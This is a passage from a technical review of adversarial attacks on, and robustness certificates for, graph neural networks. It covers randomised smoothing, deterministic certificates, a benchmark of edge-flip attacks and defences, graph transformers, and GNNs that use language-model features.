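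The method also works on larger graphs such as ogbn-arxiv, where training took less than 20 GB of memory. After training, an attacker needed about twice as many edge flips to push accuracy below that of a network that ignores the edges.

Developers have since used simpler forms of adversarial training. In 2025, for example, Galli and colleagues tested intrusion detectors that had been hardened by training on added harmless traffic instead of on an attack recomputed at each step.

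### Bounds from opposite sides

The attacks in these tests followed the gradients of the trained model, so they were adaptive. A better attack might still do more damage. A certificate can rule this out for the changes it covers, but failed attacks cannot, however many are tried.

Suppose an attack changes a node's label with five flips, and a certificate proves that one or two flips cannot change it. The smallest successful attack on that node must then use three, four or five flips. A stronger attack could lower the upper limit, and a tighter certificate could raise the lower one. Similarly, the model's worst-case accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under a known attack and no lower than the accuracy that certificates guarantee. These ranges are valid only if the attack and certificates concern the same model and the same kinds of change.

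A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predicted labels are both correct and certified for a given budget.

### Certifying a majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify predictions based on any GNN, because it uses only the GNN's output. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted it to sparse graphs. The defender does the following:

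1. Make many random copies of the graph. In each copy, delete every existing edge with probability p₋ and add every missing edge with probability p₊.
2. Run the GNN on each copy and count its label for the target node as one vote.
3. Predict the label with the most votes.
4. Use the vote count to calculate a cautious lower estimate p* of the probability that a random copy votes for this label.
5. Calculate how low that probability could fall if an attacker inserted up to rₐ edges and deleted up to r_d. If it stays above one half, the prediction is certified for that budget.

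The separate rates matter because a graph contains few of its possible edges. If the defender flipped every pair in Cora-ML with probability 0.01, each node would gain about 28 random links, while the average node has about six real ones. Certifying large changes would require a much higher rate. With two rates, the defender can delete many edges and add only a few.

The calculation in step 5 is simplest when the defender only deletes edges. Suppose p₋ = 0.8, p₊ = 0 and 95% of the copies vote for the winning label. An attacker then inserts one false edge. The random deletion removes that edge in 80% of the copies, and those copies look like copies of the clean graph. At least 0.8 × 0.95 = 76% of all copies therefore still vote for the winning label. With k false edges, the minimum is 0.8ᵏ × 0.95.

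Suppose the attacker deletes k real edges instead. Random deletion removes all k of these edges in a share s = 0.8ᵏ of the copies of the clean graph, and every copy of the attacked graph lacks them too. In the worst case, all the votes against the winning label, which are 5% of the total, come from that share of the clean copies. The winning label therefore keeps at least 1 − 0.05/s of the vote on the attacked graph.

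| Changed edges | Minimum vote after insertions | Minimum vote after deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 94% |
| 2 | 61% | 92% |
| 3 | 49% | 90% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |

The defender can certify the prediction against two insertions or ten deletions. An attack with three insertions could still fail, because the worst-case calculation allows for any vote by the GNN on a graph that still contains a false edge.

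When the defender also adds edges, more kinds of copy can arise from both the clean and the attacked graph. Bojchevski and colleagues group the copies by q, the number of the attacker's rₐ + r_d pairs that the noise has flipped in the clean graph. A copy in group q is

[ p₊/(1 − p₋) ]^(q − r_d) · [ p₋/(1 − p₊) ]^(q − rₐ)

times as likely to come from the clean graph as from the attacked one. In the worst case, the votes for the winning label come from the groups where this ratio is highest, since those copies become rarest after the attack. The defender fills the groups in that order until their total probability on the clean graph reaches p*, then adds up their probability on the attacked graph. There are only rₐ + r_d + 1 groups, so this step takes no longer on a large graph than on a small one.

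Collecting the votes takes most of the computing time. Bojchevski and colleagues used one million random copies and certified all test nodes in Cora-ML in less than 25 minutes. Their certificates hold with 99% confidence, not certainty, because p* is estimated from a sample. They cover the majority vote and not the GNN itself, so an operator who deploys the GNN without the voting has no guarantee.

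Insertions, the changes attackers use most, were the hardest to certify. Bojchevski and colleagues suggest that deletion certificates can help if the attacker has already inserted false edges, because deleting those edges from the observed graph recovers the clean one. A certificate for ten deletions therefore shows that up to ten false edges did not change the label. This holds only for fixed weights, so it does not cover harm that the false edges did during training.

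### What a high certified accuracy can hide

Gosch and colleagues applied these certificates to their models on Citeseer, with p₋ = 0.6 and p₊ = 0.01. The table shows certified accuracy for three budgets. At a budget of zero, certified accuracy is roughly the majority vote's accuracy on the clean graph.

| Model | Training | No changes | 3 insertions | 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
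| Soft-Median | ordinary | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can be wide, as it was for the GCN. Without smoothing, the GCN still labelled 45.3% of the nodes correctly when LR-BCD changed 25% of the edges. With smoothing, only 1.7% of the nodes had a correct label certified against three insertions. The smoothed and unsmoothed GCNs are different classifiers, and the random noise alone lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3%, so most of the certificate's weakness here comes from the noise that certification requires.

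The noise hardly affected the adversarially trained GPRGNN's performance. On a graph of this size, p₊ = 0.01 gives each node at least 20 random links, while p₋ = 0.6 removes most of its real ones. A model that scores 72.3% under those conditions probably relies mainly on node features. Its certificates are valid, but they provide little evidence about whether it can use real edges while resisting false ones.

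### An exact certificate for PageRank models

For some GNNs, a defender can calculate the worst possible attack exactly, without random copies. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) does this for a model that first uses a neural network to compute class scores for every node from its features. The score of a target t is then a weighted average of these scores, with weights from personalised PageRank. These weights are based on a walker who starts at t and, at each step, follows a random link with probability 0.85 or otherwise jumps back to t. A node's weight is the share of time the walker spends there.

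For example, suppose t has a value of +0.2 and its only neighbour, which has no other links, has a value of +1. The walker spends 54% of the time at t and 46% at the neighbour, so the average is 0.57. If an attacker links t to a node with a value of −1 and no other links, the walker divides the 46% equally between the two neighbours, and the average drops to 0.11.

The edges affect only where the walker goes, so the attacker's problem is to steer the walker towards nodes that favour the wrong class. If the budget limits only the changes at each node, the following method finds the best attack:

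1. Start with any permitted set of flips.
2. Calculate how much a walker starting from each node would favour the wrong class over the correct one.
3. At each node, choose the permitted flips of its outgoing links that increase this most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the flips stop changing.

If the target's margin is still positive after this attack, no permitted change can alter its label, and if the margin is negative, the attack succeeds. The bounds from attacks and certificates are therefore equal. With 10,000 edges open to change, the method took a few rounds and a few seconds.

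A limit on the total number of flips makes the problem NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead solve an easier version that gives a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound certifies the label, but a negative one is inconclusive. Bojchevski and colleagues report that certifying insertions for 50 nodes with this method took more than 12 hours, so they compared it with randomised smoothing only on deletions. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes in that comparison, although its certificates apply to the smoothed version of the model.

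The exact certificate covers insertions and deletions, but in the experiments the attacker could not remove a set of links that kept the graph connected. The largest certified budget depended on a node's degree. In one setting, the attacker could change up to d − 1 outgoing links at a node with d of them, so it could change none at a node with only one.

Since the worst margin is exact, a developer can also use it in training to solve the inner maximization that adversarial training usually approximates. Bojchevski and Günnemann did this for deletions and increased the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the budget used in training. On Citeseer, the F1 score on clean data rose from 0.70 to as much as 0.73. Lowering the probability of following a link also made the model more robust, because the walker then stays closer to the target, and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage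 point.

### Certifying many nodes together

A certificate for one node assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that node. Adding up these certificates can therefore badly understate how many labels stay the same under a global attack. Suppose 100 nodes are in separate parts of a graph, and it takes two nearby edge flips to change the label of any one of them. With a budget of two flips, no node can be certified individually. But if the attacker cannot link the separate parts, the attack can change only one of the 100 labels.

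A collective certificate gives a lower bound on how many nodes will keep their predicted labels when all the predictions are made on the same altered graph. Schuchardt and colleagues published one for GNNs in 2021. Compared with certifying each node separately, it tightens the bound most when each edge affects only a small part of the graph, as in a two-layer GCN. It does not identify which labels will stay the same, and it gives no extra help to an operator concerned about one particular node.

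### Deterministic certificates

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a fixed division of the graph instead of random copies, so its guarantee does not depend on a sample. A hash function assigns each edge to one of T subgraphs, all of which keep every node and its features. The same GNN labels the target node in each subgraph, and a majority vote decides the final label. Each inserted or deleted edge belongs to only one subgraph, so it can change at most one vote.

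If the winning label has 24 of 30 votes and the runner-up has four, ten changed votes would at most bring them level at 14 each. The certified budget is half the gap, or ten flips, if ties go to the original winner, and it can never exceed half the number of votes, T/2.

A second version also handles injected nodes with any number of edges. It splits every edge into two directed edges and puts all of a node's outgoing edges in the same subgraph, so an injected node can influence others in only one subgraph. Both versions cover any mix of edge, node and feature changes after training, although in the first version a changed node uses one unit of the budget for each of its edges.

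Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for 200 changed edges, far more than randomised smoothing achieved. This requires at least 400 subgraphs by their formula, but their default for node classification is 30, so the result presumably comes from one of the larger settings they tested.

Splitting Cora-ML's 8,416 edges among 400 subgraphs, however, leaves only about 21 in each. A node with six links has a neighbour in at most six subgraphs. In the rest it is isolated, so the GNN classifies it from its own features alone and gives it the same label every time. That label gets at least 394 of the 400 votes, which certifies it against about 194 edge flips. More generally, with T subgraphs, a node with d links gets a certified budget of at least about T/2 − d, whatever the GNN has learned.

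On sparse graphs, a large certified budget therefore mostly reflects how well the GNN classifies isolated nodes. A network that ignores the edges would be certified against any number of edge flips, so it is the natural baseline. Li and Wang instead used two other certificates as baselines. On PubMed, AGNNCert with a GCN scored 81% to 82% on clean data. A network without edges scored 84.1% in tests by Jin and colleagues, who used a smaller share of the nodes for training.

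Clean accuracy fell by up to five points compared with an ordinary GCN, from 86% to 81% on PubMed and from 73% to 68% on Cora-ML. Testing on Cora-ML took about 7 seconds instead of 0.01. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, using 80 subgraphs lowered accuracy from 72% to 68% and raised the test time from 1.1 to 107 seconds. With 80 subgraphs, the certified budget can be at most 40.

Li and Wang warn that AGNNCert may fail if an attacker has poisoned the model during training. All the votes come from one set of weights, so a poisoned graph could change many votes at once. PGNNCert, another deterministic certificate from 2025, addresses poisoning. Training a separate model on each subgraph could extend the voting argument to poisoning, because a false edge could corrupt only one model, but each model would have fewer edges to learn from.

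### Using certificates to attack

Certified budgets can also help an attacker choose targets. *Turning Strengths into Weaknesses* (2023) uses randomised smoothing to estimate how many changes each node can withstand, then builds these estimates into the attacker's loss. The method can be added to existing evasion and poisoning attacks.

For example, an attacker could divide each node's loss by one plus its certified budget. A node certified for four flips would count one-fifth as much as a node certified for none, so a gradient attack would use most of its flips on the second node. PGA follows a similar strategy with simpler measures, selecting nodes with small margins and few links.

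A low certified budget does not prove that a node is easy to attack. In the voting example, the certificate stopped at two insertions because it had to hold for any possible GNN, and the actual GNN might withstand many more. The estimates are also less reliable if the victim does not use majority voting, because they then describe a different classifier. These errors only waste some of the attacker's flips, but a defender who relies on a certificate needs it to hold for the exact model in use.

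## How vulnerable are current models in controlled comparisons?

Researchers who introduce an attack or a defence usually design their own test, including the target nodes and the settings of the victim models, so published figures are hard to compare. In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that tests many attacks and defences under one set of rules.

### How the benchmark works

The benchmark uses Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and two heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. The seven attacks are Nettack, FGA, PGD, PR-BCD, SGA, GOttack and a nearly random baseline called L1D-RND. The abstract mentions eight defences, but the text and tables cover nine. The benchmark also includes four undefended GNNs: GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA.

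On all graphs except ogbn-arxiv, the researchers used five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. For each split, they did the following:

1. Train each victim model on the clean graph with many combinations of settings, and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. Do the same for the attackers' surrogate models.
2. Choose 50 test nodes that the victim classifies correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten at random.
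3. Attack each target separately with one to five edge flips, and record whether the victim mislabels it. This measures evasion.
4. Retrain the victim on the altered graph and check again. This measures poisoning.

They ran the last three steps three times per split. The benchmark took 453,461 experiments, counting each training of a model as one, and 354,501 of these were used to choose settings. The attacks are grey-box, and their surrogate model stays the same regardless of the victim model. SGA uses SGC as its surrogate, and the other gradient-based attacks use a GCN.

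### What one changed edge can do

The table shows the share of targets on Cora that a GCN and GNNGuard misclassified after one edge flip.

| Attack | GCN, evasion | GNNGuard, evasion | GCN, poisoning | GNNGuard, poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.20% | 6.27% | 15.47% | 6.93% |
| FGA | 27.87% | 6.67% | 30.00% | 7.47% |
| Nettack | 29.60% | 6.80% | 33.47% | 7.47% |
| PGD | 29.33% | 6.80% | 31.73% | 6.93% |
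| PR-BCD | 32.13% | 8.13% | 32.80% | 8.93% |
| SGA | 26.27% | 8.40% | 29.33% | 9.60% |
| GOttack | 28.53% | 8.40% | 33.33% | 10.27% |

Each of the six optimised attacks misled the GCN on more than a quarter of the targets, while GNNGuard kept the rate near 10% or below. The standard deviations of the evasion rates for GNNGuard, 2.6 to 5.0 points, are too large to tell which attack works best against it. With five flips, Nettack's evasion rate rose to 63.73% for the GCN and 25.07% for GNNGuard.

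The other defences helped much less on Cora. The next table gives the one-flip evasion rate averaged over the seven attacks. The averages for the undefended GCN were calculated from its separate results. GARNET rebuilds the graph from its largest singular values and then prunes it. GCORN and NoisyGNN change the training, and ElasticGNN smooths features in a way that tolerates large differences across a few edges.

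| Model | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 26.7% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| RGCN | 26.8% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| NoisyGNN | 23.7% | 57.4% | 45.9% |
| ElasticGNN | 22.5% | 15.6% | 13.0% |
| GCORN | 22.3% | 18.1% | 15.3% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | – | – |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| RUNG | 18.6% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| GRAND | 16.3% | 4.4% | 2.3% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 31.4% | 0.0% |

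RGCN did no better than an ordinary GCN on Cora, even though none of these attacks was designed to defeat it. In Ngo and colleagues' results for Cora, all nine defences had higher one-flip misclassification rates under poisoning than under evasion, although they write that poisoning is generally easier to defend against.

### A baseline that hardly searches

L1D-RND chooses which edges to flip without using a surrogate model or computing gradients. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it randomly samples nodes not linked to the target and links the target to the one with the most links. To delete one, it randomly samples the target's neighbours and removes the one whose features, together with those of its neighbours, have the largest total size. Attacking 50 targets in Cora with one flip each took 0.17 seconds, compared with 19.7 seconds for Nettack.

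The L1D-RND baseline was the weakest attack on undefended models of homophilous graphs, as expected for a GCN, which gives little weight to a neighbour with many links. Yet it had the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests on defended models. It was the best attack on GRAND in 26 of 30 tests.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that some defences are built to resist optimised attacks and work poorly against simpler changes. Choosing well-connected neighbours probably matters too. L1D-RND, which uses links to high-degree nodes and needs no information about the defence, was the second-best attack on GARNET. Like SVD-GCN, GARNET relies on the largest singular values, and the 2022 adaptive study had already found that links to high-degree nodes were especially effective against SVD-GCN.

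If a new attack cannot beat L1D-RND on a defended model, the results don't show that its search is useful against that model. Withstanding Nettack or FGA also doesn't show that a defence is robust if a few links to popular nodes can do more damage.

### How the choice of targets changes the result

Most earlier studies followed the Nettack paper in choosing some targets by classification margin and others at random, so their samples contained few well-connected nodes. The table shows the average evasion rate by the target's number of links for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD against the four undefended models.

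| Links at target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline is not perfectly smooth. On Cora, the rate is 29% for nodes with nine links and 47% for nodes with 12. Misclassification rates for the high-degree targets on the three homophilous graphs ranged from 5% to 28% under poisoning with no defence.

High-degree nodes did much worse in the original Nettack experiments, but there the attack budget grew with degree, whereas the benchmark never allows more than five flips. Attacking high-degree nodes therefore takes more flips, but it can still succeed.

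Including degree in the selection lowered misclassification rates by 9.8 points on average and by 15.0 points on PubMed. The largest reported drop was about 26 points, for PR-BCD with three flips against a GCN on PubMed. An average over targets therefore depends heavily on which nodes are sampled. For example, a bank protecting its best-connected customers would need different figures from the same experiment than a bank concerned about new accounts.

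### How the choice of model settings changes the result

Many earlier papers attacked models with fixed settings, although an operator would normally tune a model before using it. Ngo and colleagues repeated their attacks without tuning, and misclassification rates changed by an average of 5.2 points and a maximum of 19.1. For SGA poisoning attacks on GIN, the change averaged 15.3 points across budgets. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed some were more robust, especially GraphSAGE.

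The changes were large enough to alter the ranking of attacks. Tuning made L1D-RND 9.2 points less effective against GIN and GraphSAGE, and the attack fell almost three places.

The benchmark tuned each defence on clean data, so its results describe models that an operator might choose for accuracy, which may not be the most robust versions. It also tried different numbers of settings for each defence, from six combinations for Jaccard-GCN to 4,374 for GRAND. The 2022 adaptive study instead tuned each defence to withstand attacks without losing clean accuracy.

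### Results under heterophily

The ranking of attacks almost reverses on heterophilous graphs. Nettack's average rank went from 1.64 on the homophilous graphs to 5.48 on the heterophilous ones, while L1D-RND's went from 6.27 to 2.33. The table shows how often each attack misled an undefended GCN on Squirrel in the evasion setting.

| Attack | 1 flip | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 1.87% | 2.13% |
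| GOttack | 13.33% | 13.60% |
| L1D-RND | 24.93% | 71.47% |
| PGD | 47.73% | 64.80% |
| SGA | 52.00% | 66.80% |
| FGA | 62.40% | 71.60% |
| PR-BCD | 69.87% | 73.07% |

Nettack tends to choose false neighbours with few links, GOttack targets nodes on the periphery of the graph, and L1D-RND tends to choose nodes with many links. The results of these attacks suggest that well-connected nodes make better false neighbours on Squirrel, but the benchmark does not isolate this factor. The one-flip result for L1D-RND has a standard deviation of 33 points, so its success varied greatly between runs.

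Squirrel averages at least 40 links per node, so one extra link should barely change the average over most nodes' neighbours. But neighbours in a heterophilous graph often have different labels, so many nodes may have small classification margins despite their many links.

One edge flip caused an average of 34.0% of targets to be misclassified on the two heterophilous graphs, compared with 27.8% on the homophilous graphs. With five flips, the average was lower on the heterophilous graphs (46.9%) than on the homophilous graphs (52.2%). The averages for the two groups cover different sets of models, because PNA finished on neither heterophilous graph and GIN finished on only one of them, Chameleon.

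Some of the best results for defences on these graphs are misleading. On Chameleon, GNNGuard deleted every edge, so no edge attack could change its predictions and its misclassification rate was zero. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the victim already classifies correctly, so even a very inaccurate model can get a perfect score if it ignores the edges. Comparisons of defences therefore need to include clean accuracy as well.

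In the evasion setting with one edge flip, every attack misled RUNG on less than 3% of targets on both Squirrel and Chameleon. When RUNG was retrained on the altered graph, FGA misled it on 20.5% of targets on Squirrel and 16.4% on Chameleon. In one passage, Ngo and colleagues treat the low misclassification rates of RUNG and GRAND in the evasion setting under heterophily as evidence that these defences fail there. This misreads the figures, since lower rates mean greater robustness.

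### Few attacks can handle ogbn-arxiv

Only L1D-RND, PR-BCD and SGA completed the tests on ogbn-arxiv within the 120-hour limit, and only against an undefended GCN and GraphSAGE. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack fit in memory but took about 362 seconds to prepare for each target and 894 seconds to choose each flip. At that speed, one run with 50 targets and five flips each would take about 67 hours, and the benchmark required three runs. SGA needed about half a second per target for one flip.

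| Attack | GCN, 1 flip | GCN, 5 flips | GraphSAGE, 1 flip | GraphSAGE, 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 16.00% | 36.67% | 16.67% | 34.67% |
| PR-BCD | 23.33% | 39.33% | 20.67% | 28.00% |
| SGA | 36.67% | 58.67% | 40.67% | 71.33% |

These evasion results, which come from a single split, show that one edge flip can still mislead a GNN on a graph of this size. PR-BCD, which was built for large graphs, did worse than L1D-RND against GraphSAGE in most tests. Its surrogate was a GCN, so its flips may have transferred poorly to GraphSAGE.

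### What the missing adaptive attacks mean

In nearly all these tests, the attacker looked for edges that would make an ordinary GNN misclassify nodes. GNNGuard's low rates on Cora therefore show that it can resist edges chosen without regard to its filter. Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence because, in practice, neither side may know the other's methods. Their approach is reasonable for measuring the risk from an uninformed attacker, but it cannot show how robust a defence is. Adaptive local attacks had already overcome GNNGuard in the 2022 study.

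The researchers took one step in this direction by also running PR-BCD with the defended model in place of the surrogate, and they report that the differences were marginal. This test accounts for 1,500 of the benchmark's 98,960 attack experiments.

The finding is weak evidence that knowing the defence helps an attacker little. PR-BCD follows the defended model's gradients, but some defences make those gradients uninformative. For example, if a filter deletes a weak link before the model uses it, the gradient for that link is zero, even when a slightly different link would pass the filter and do harm. Switching the attack to the defended model, as in the secondary attack in *Graph Agent Network*, does not by itself solve this problem. If the switched attack does no better than an ordinary transfer attack, the reason may be a poor search or a robust defence, and this test does not distinguish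 between them.

### Are graph transformers harder to attack?

The models in the benchmark all pass messages along edges. In a graph transformer, every node can instead draw on every other node, whether or not they are linked. The model learns how much attention αᵢⱼ node i pays to node j:

αᵢⱼ = exp(wᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(wᵢₖ),

where wᵢⱼ is a score computed from the two nodes' representations. The edges usually enter through positional encodings, numbers that describe where a node is in the graph. A model called Graphormer, for example, adds a learned value to wᵢⱼ that depends on the number of steps between i and j. An attacker who adds one edge can shorten many of these distances at once.

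In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) designed the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers. Standard gradient attacks fail because parts of these models, such as those that use whole-number distances between nodes, do not change smoothly with the strength of an edge. During the search, the researchers replaced these parts with smooth versions that give the same output when every edge is either present or absent. For Graphormer, they gave an edge of strength s a length of 1/s and interpolated between the learned values for whole-number distances.

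Suppose two nodes are four steps apart and the attacker considers linking them. At strength 0.1, the link has a length of 10, so the distance stays at four. At strength 0.4, the link has a length of 2.5, so the model uses a value halfway between those for two and three steps. At full strength, the distance is one. The link affects this distance only once its strength exceeds 0.25, so the gradient can still miss a useful flip.

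The researchers attacked five transformers with PR-BCD. They used smooth versions of the models to find edge flips, then tested the flips on the original models. Their node classification test used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with about 117 nodes each. Each graph has six clusters, and the model must assign every node to a cluster, given one labelled node per cluster. The table shows accuracy for three of the transformers under global evasion attacks with a budget of 1%, or about 20 flips per graph. In the last column, the attacker could not change edges at labelled nodes.

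| Model | Clean | Random changes | Adaptive attack | Adaptive, labelled nodes protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% | 65.3% |
| SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

GRIT derives its encodings from random walks, and SAN from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. All three models lost more than 20 points, although much of the damage came from edge changes at the six labelled nodes. Foth and colleagues attribute this partly to the task, which provides only one label per cluster. At small attack budgets, the transformers were still more accurate under attack than a GCN and two attention-based GNNs, but their clean accuracy was also higher.

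True worst-case accuracy may be lower than these figures, because a more complete gradient does not always produce a better attack. When the attacker used only one of the two smooth replacements for Graphormer, accuracy fell to 46.8%, compared with 52.6% when it used both.

The transformers were not generally more robust on other tasks. In a test of classifying whole retweet graphs as real or fake news, the attacker added users from other graphs. With a 10% budget, Graphormer's accuracy on celebrity news fell from 98% to 38%, and GRIT's on political news fell from 98% to 34.5%. A GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers, although one transformer, SAN, held up well. These results concern node injection and whole-graph labels, so they are only indirect evidence about edge flips in node classification.

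Adversarial training made Graphormer much more robust in the fake-news test but helped a GCN only slightly. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPRGNN gained more from adversarial training than a GCN, because GPRGNN could adjust how it combined neighbours. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation for transformers, since it must recompute the positional encodings after each change to the graph. Most transformers also compare every pair of nodes, which limits these experiments to small graphs.

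### Do features from language models help?

Most of the benchmark graphs describe a paper by the words it contains. A language model can instead turn the paper's text into a vector that captures more of its meaning, which a GNN can use as the node's features. Ma, Wang and Yan tested such models in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (March 2026), combining eight ways of producing features with GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE for a total of 24 victim models.

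The researchers used six attacks that change edges, some targeted and some global, and three that change the text at the character, word or sentence level. The attacker could see the graph, the texts and some labels, but not the victim model. To compare models with different clean accuracy, the researchers measured the relative drop, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

Under attack, the models with language-model features were more accurate than a baseline with simpler text features, and they lost a smaller share of their accuracy. The advantage was clearest when the attacker changed a large share of the data. An attack that combined edge and text changes did more damage than either kind of change alone.

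One possible explanation for the robustness advantage is that the language model saw the papers and their topics during training. The researchers therefore included Tape-arxiv23, a citation network released after many of the language models, alongside Cora, PubMed and a product network. They found no systematic link between such leakage and robustness. They attribute the advantage to features that contain more information about a node's label and its place in the graph.

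Better features do not necessarily make averaging itself more robust. In the toy model, a target with the value +0.2 and two neighbours of +1 changes its label after an attacker adds three neighbours of −1. If better features double every value, three added neighbours of −2 are still enough, because the false neighbours become more distinctive too. If only the target's own value rises, from +0.2 to +1.2, the attacker needs one more insertion. A larger gain would require the model to rely more on a node's own text and less on its neighbours. TAPE, one of the feature methods, makes this easier because it prompts GPT-3.5 to predict each paper's topic from its text, and an edge attack cannot change that prediction.

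The edge attacks in this study came from earlier work on ordinary GNNs, and the attacker did not know which language model supplied the features, so the results, like those for GNNGuard in the benchmark, show resistance to an uninformed attacker. Ma and colleagues also used the language-model features to remove suspicious edges, which improved robustness and sometimes made accuracy higher than on the clean graph. An attacker who knows about this filter could look for harmful edges between papers with similar texts.
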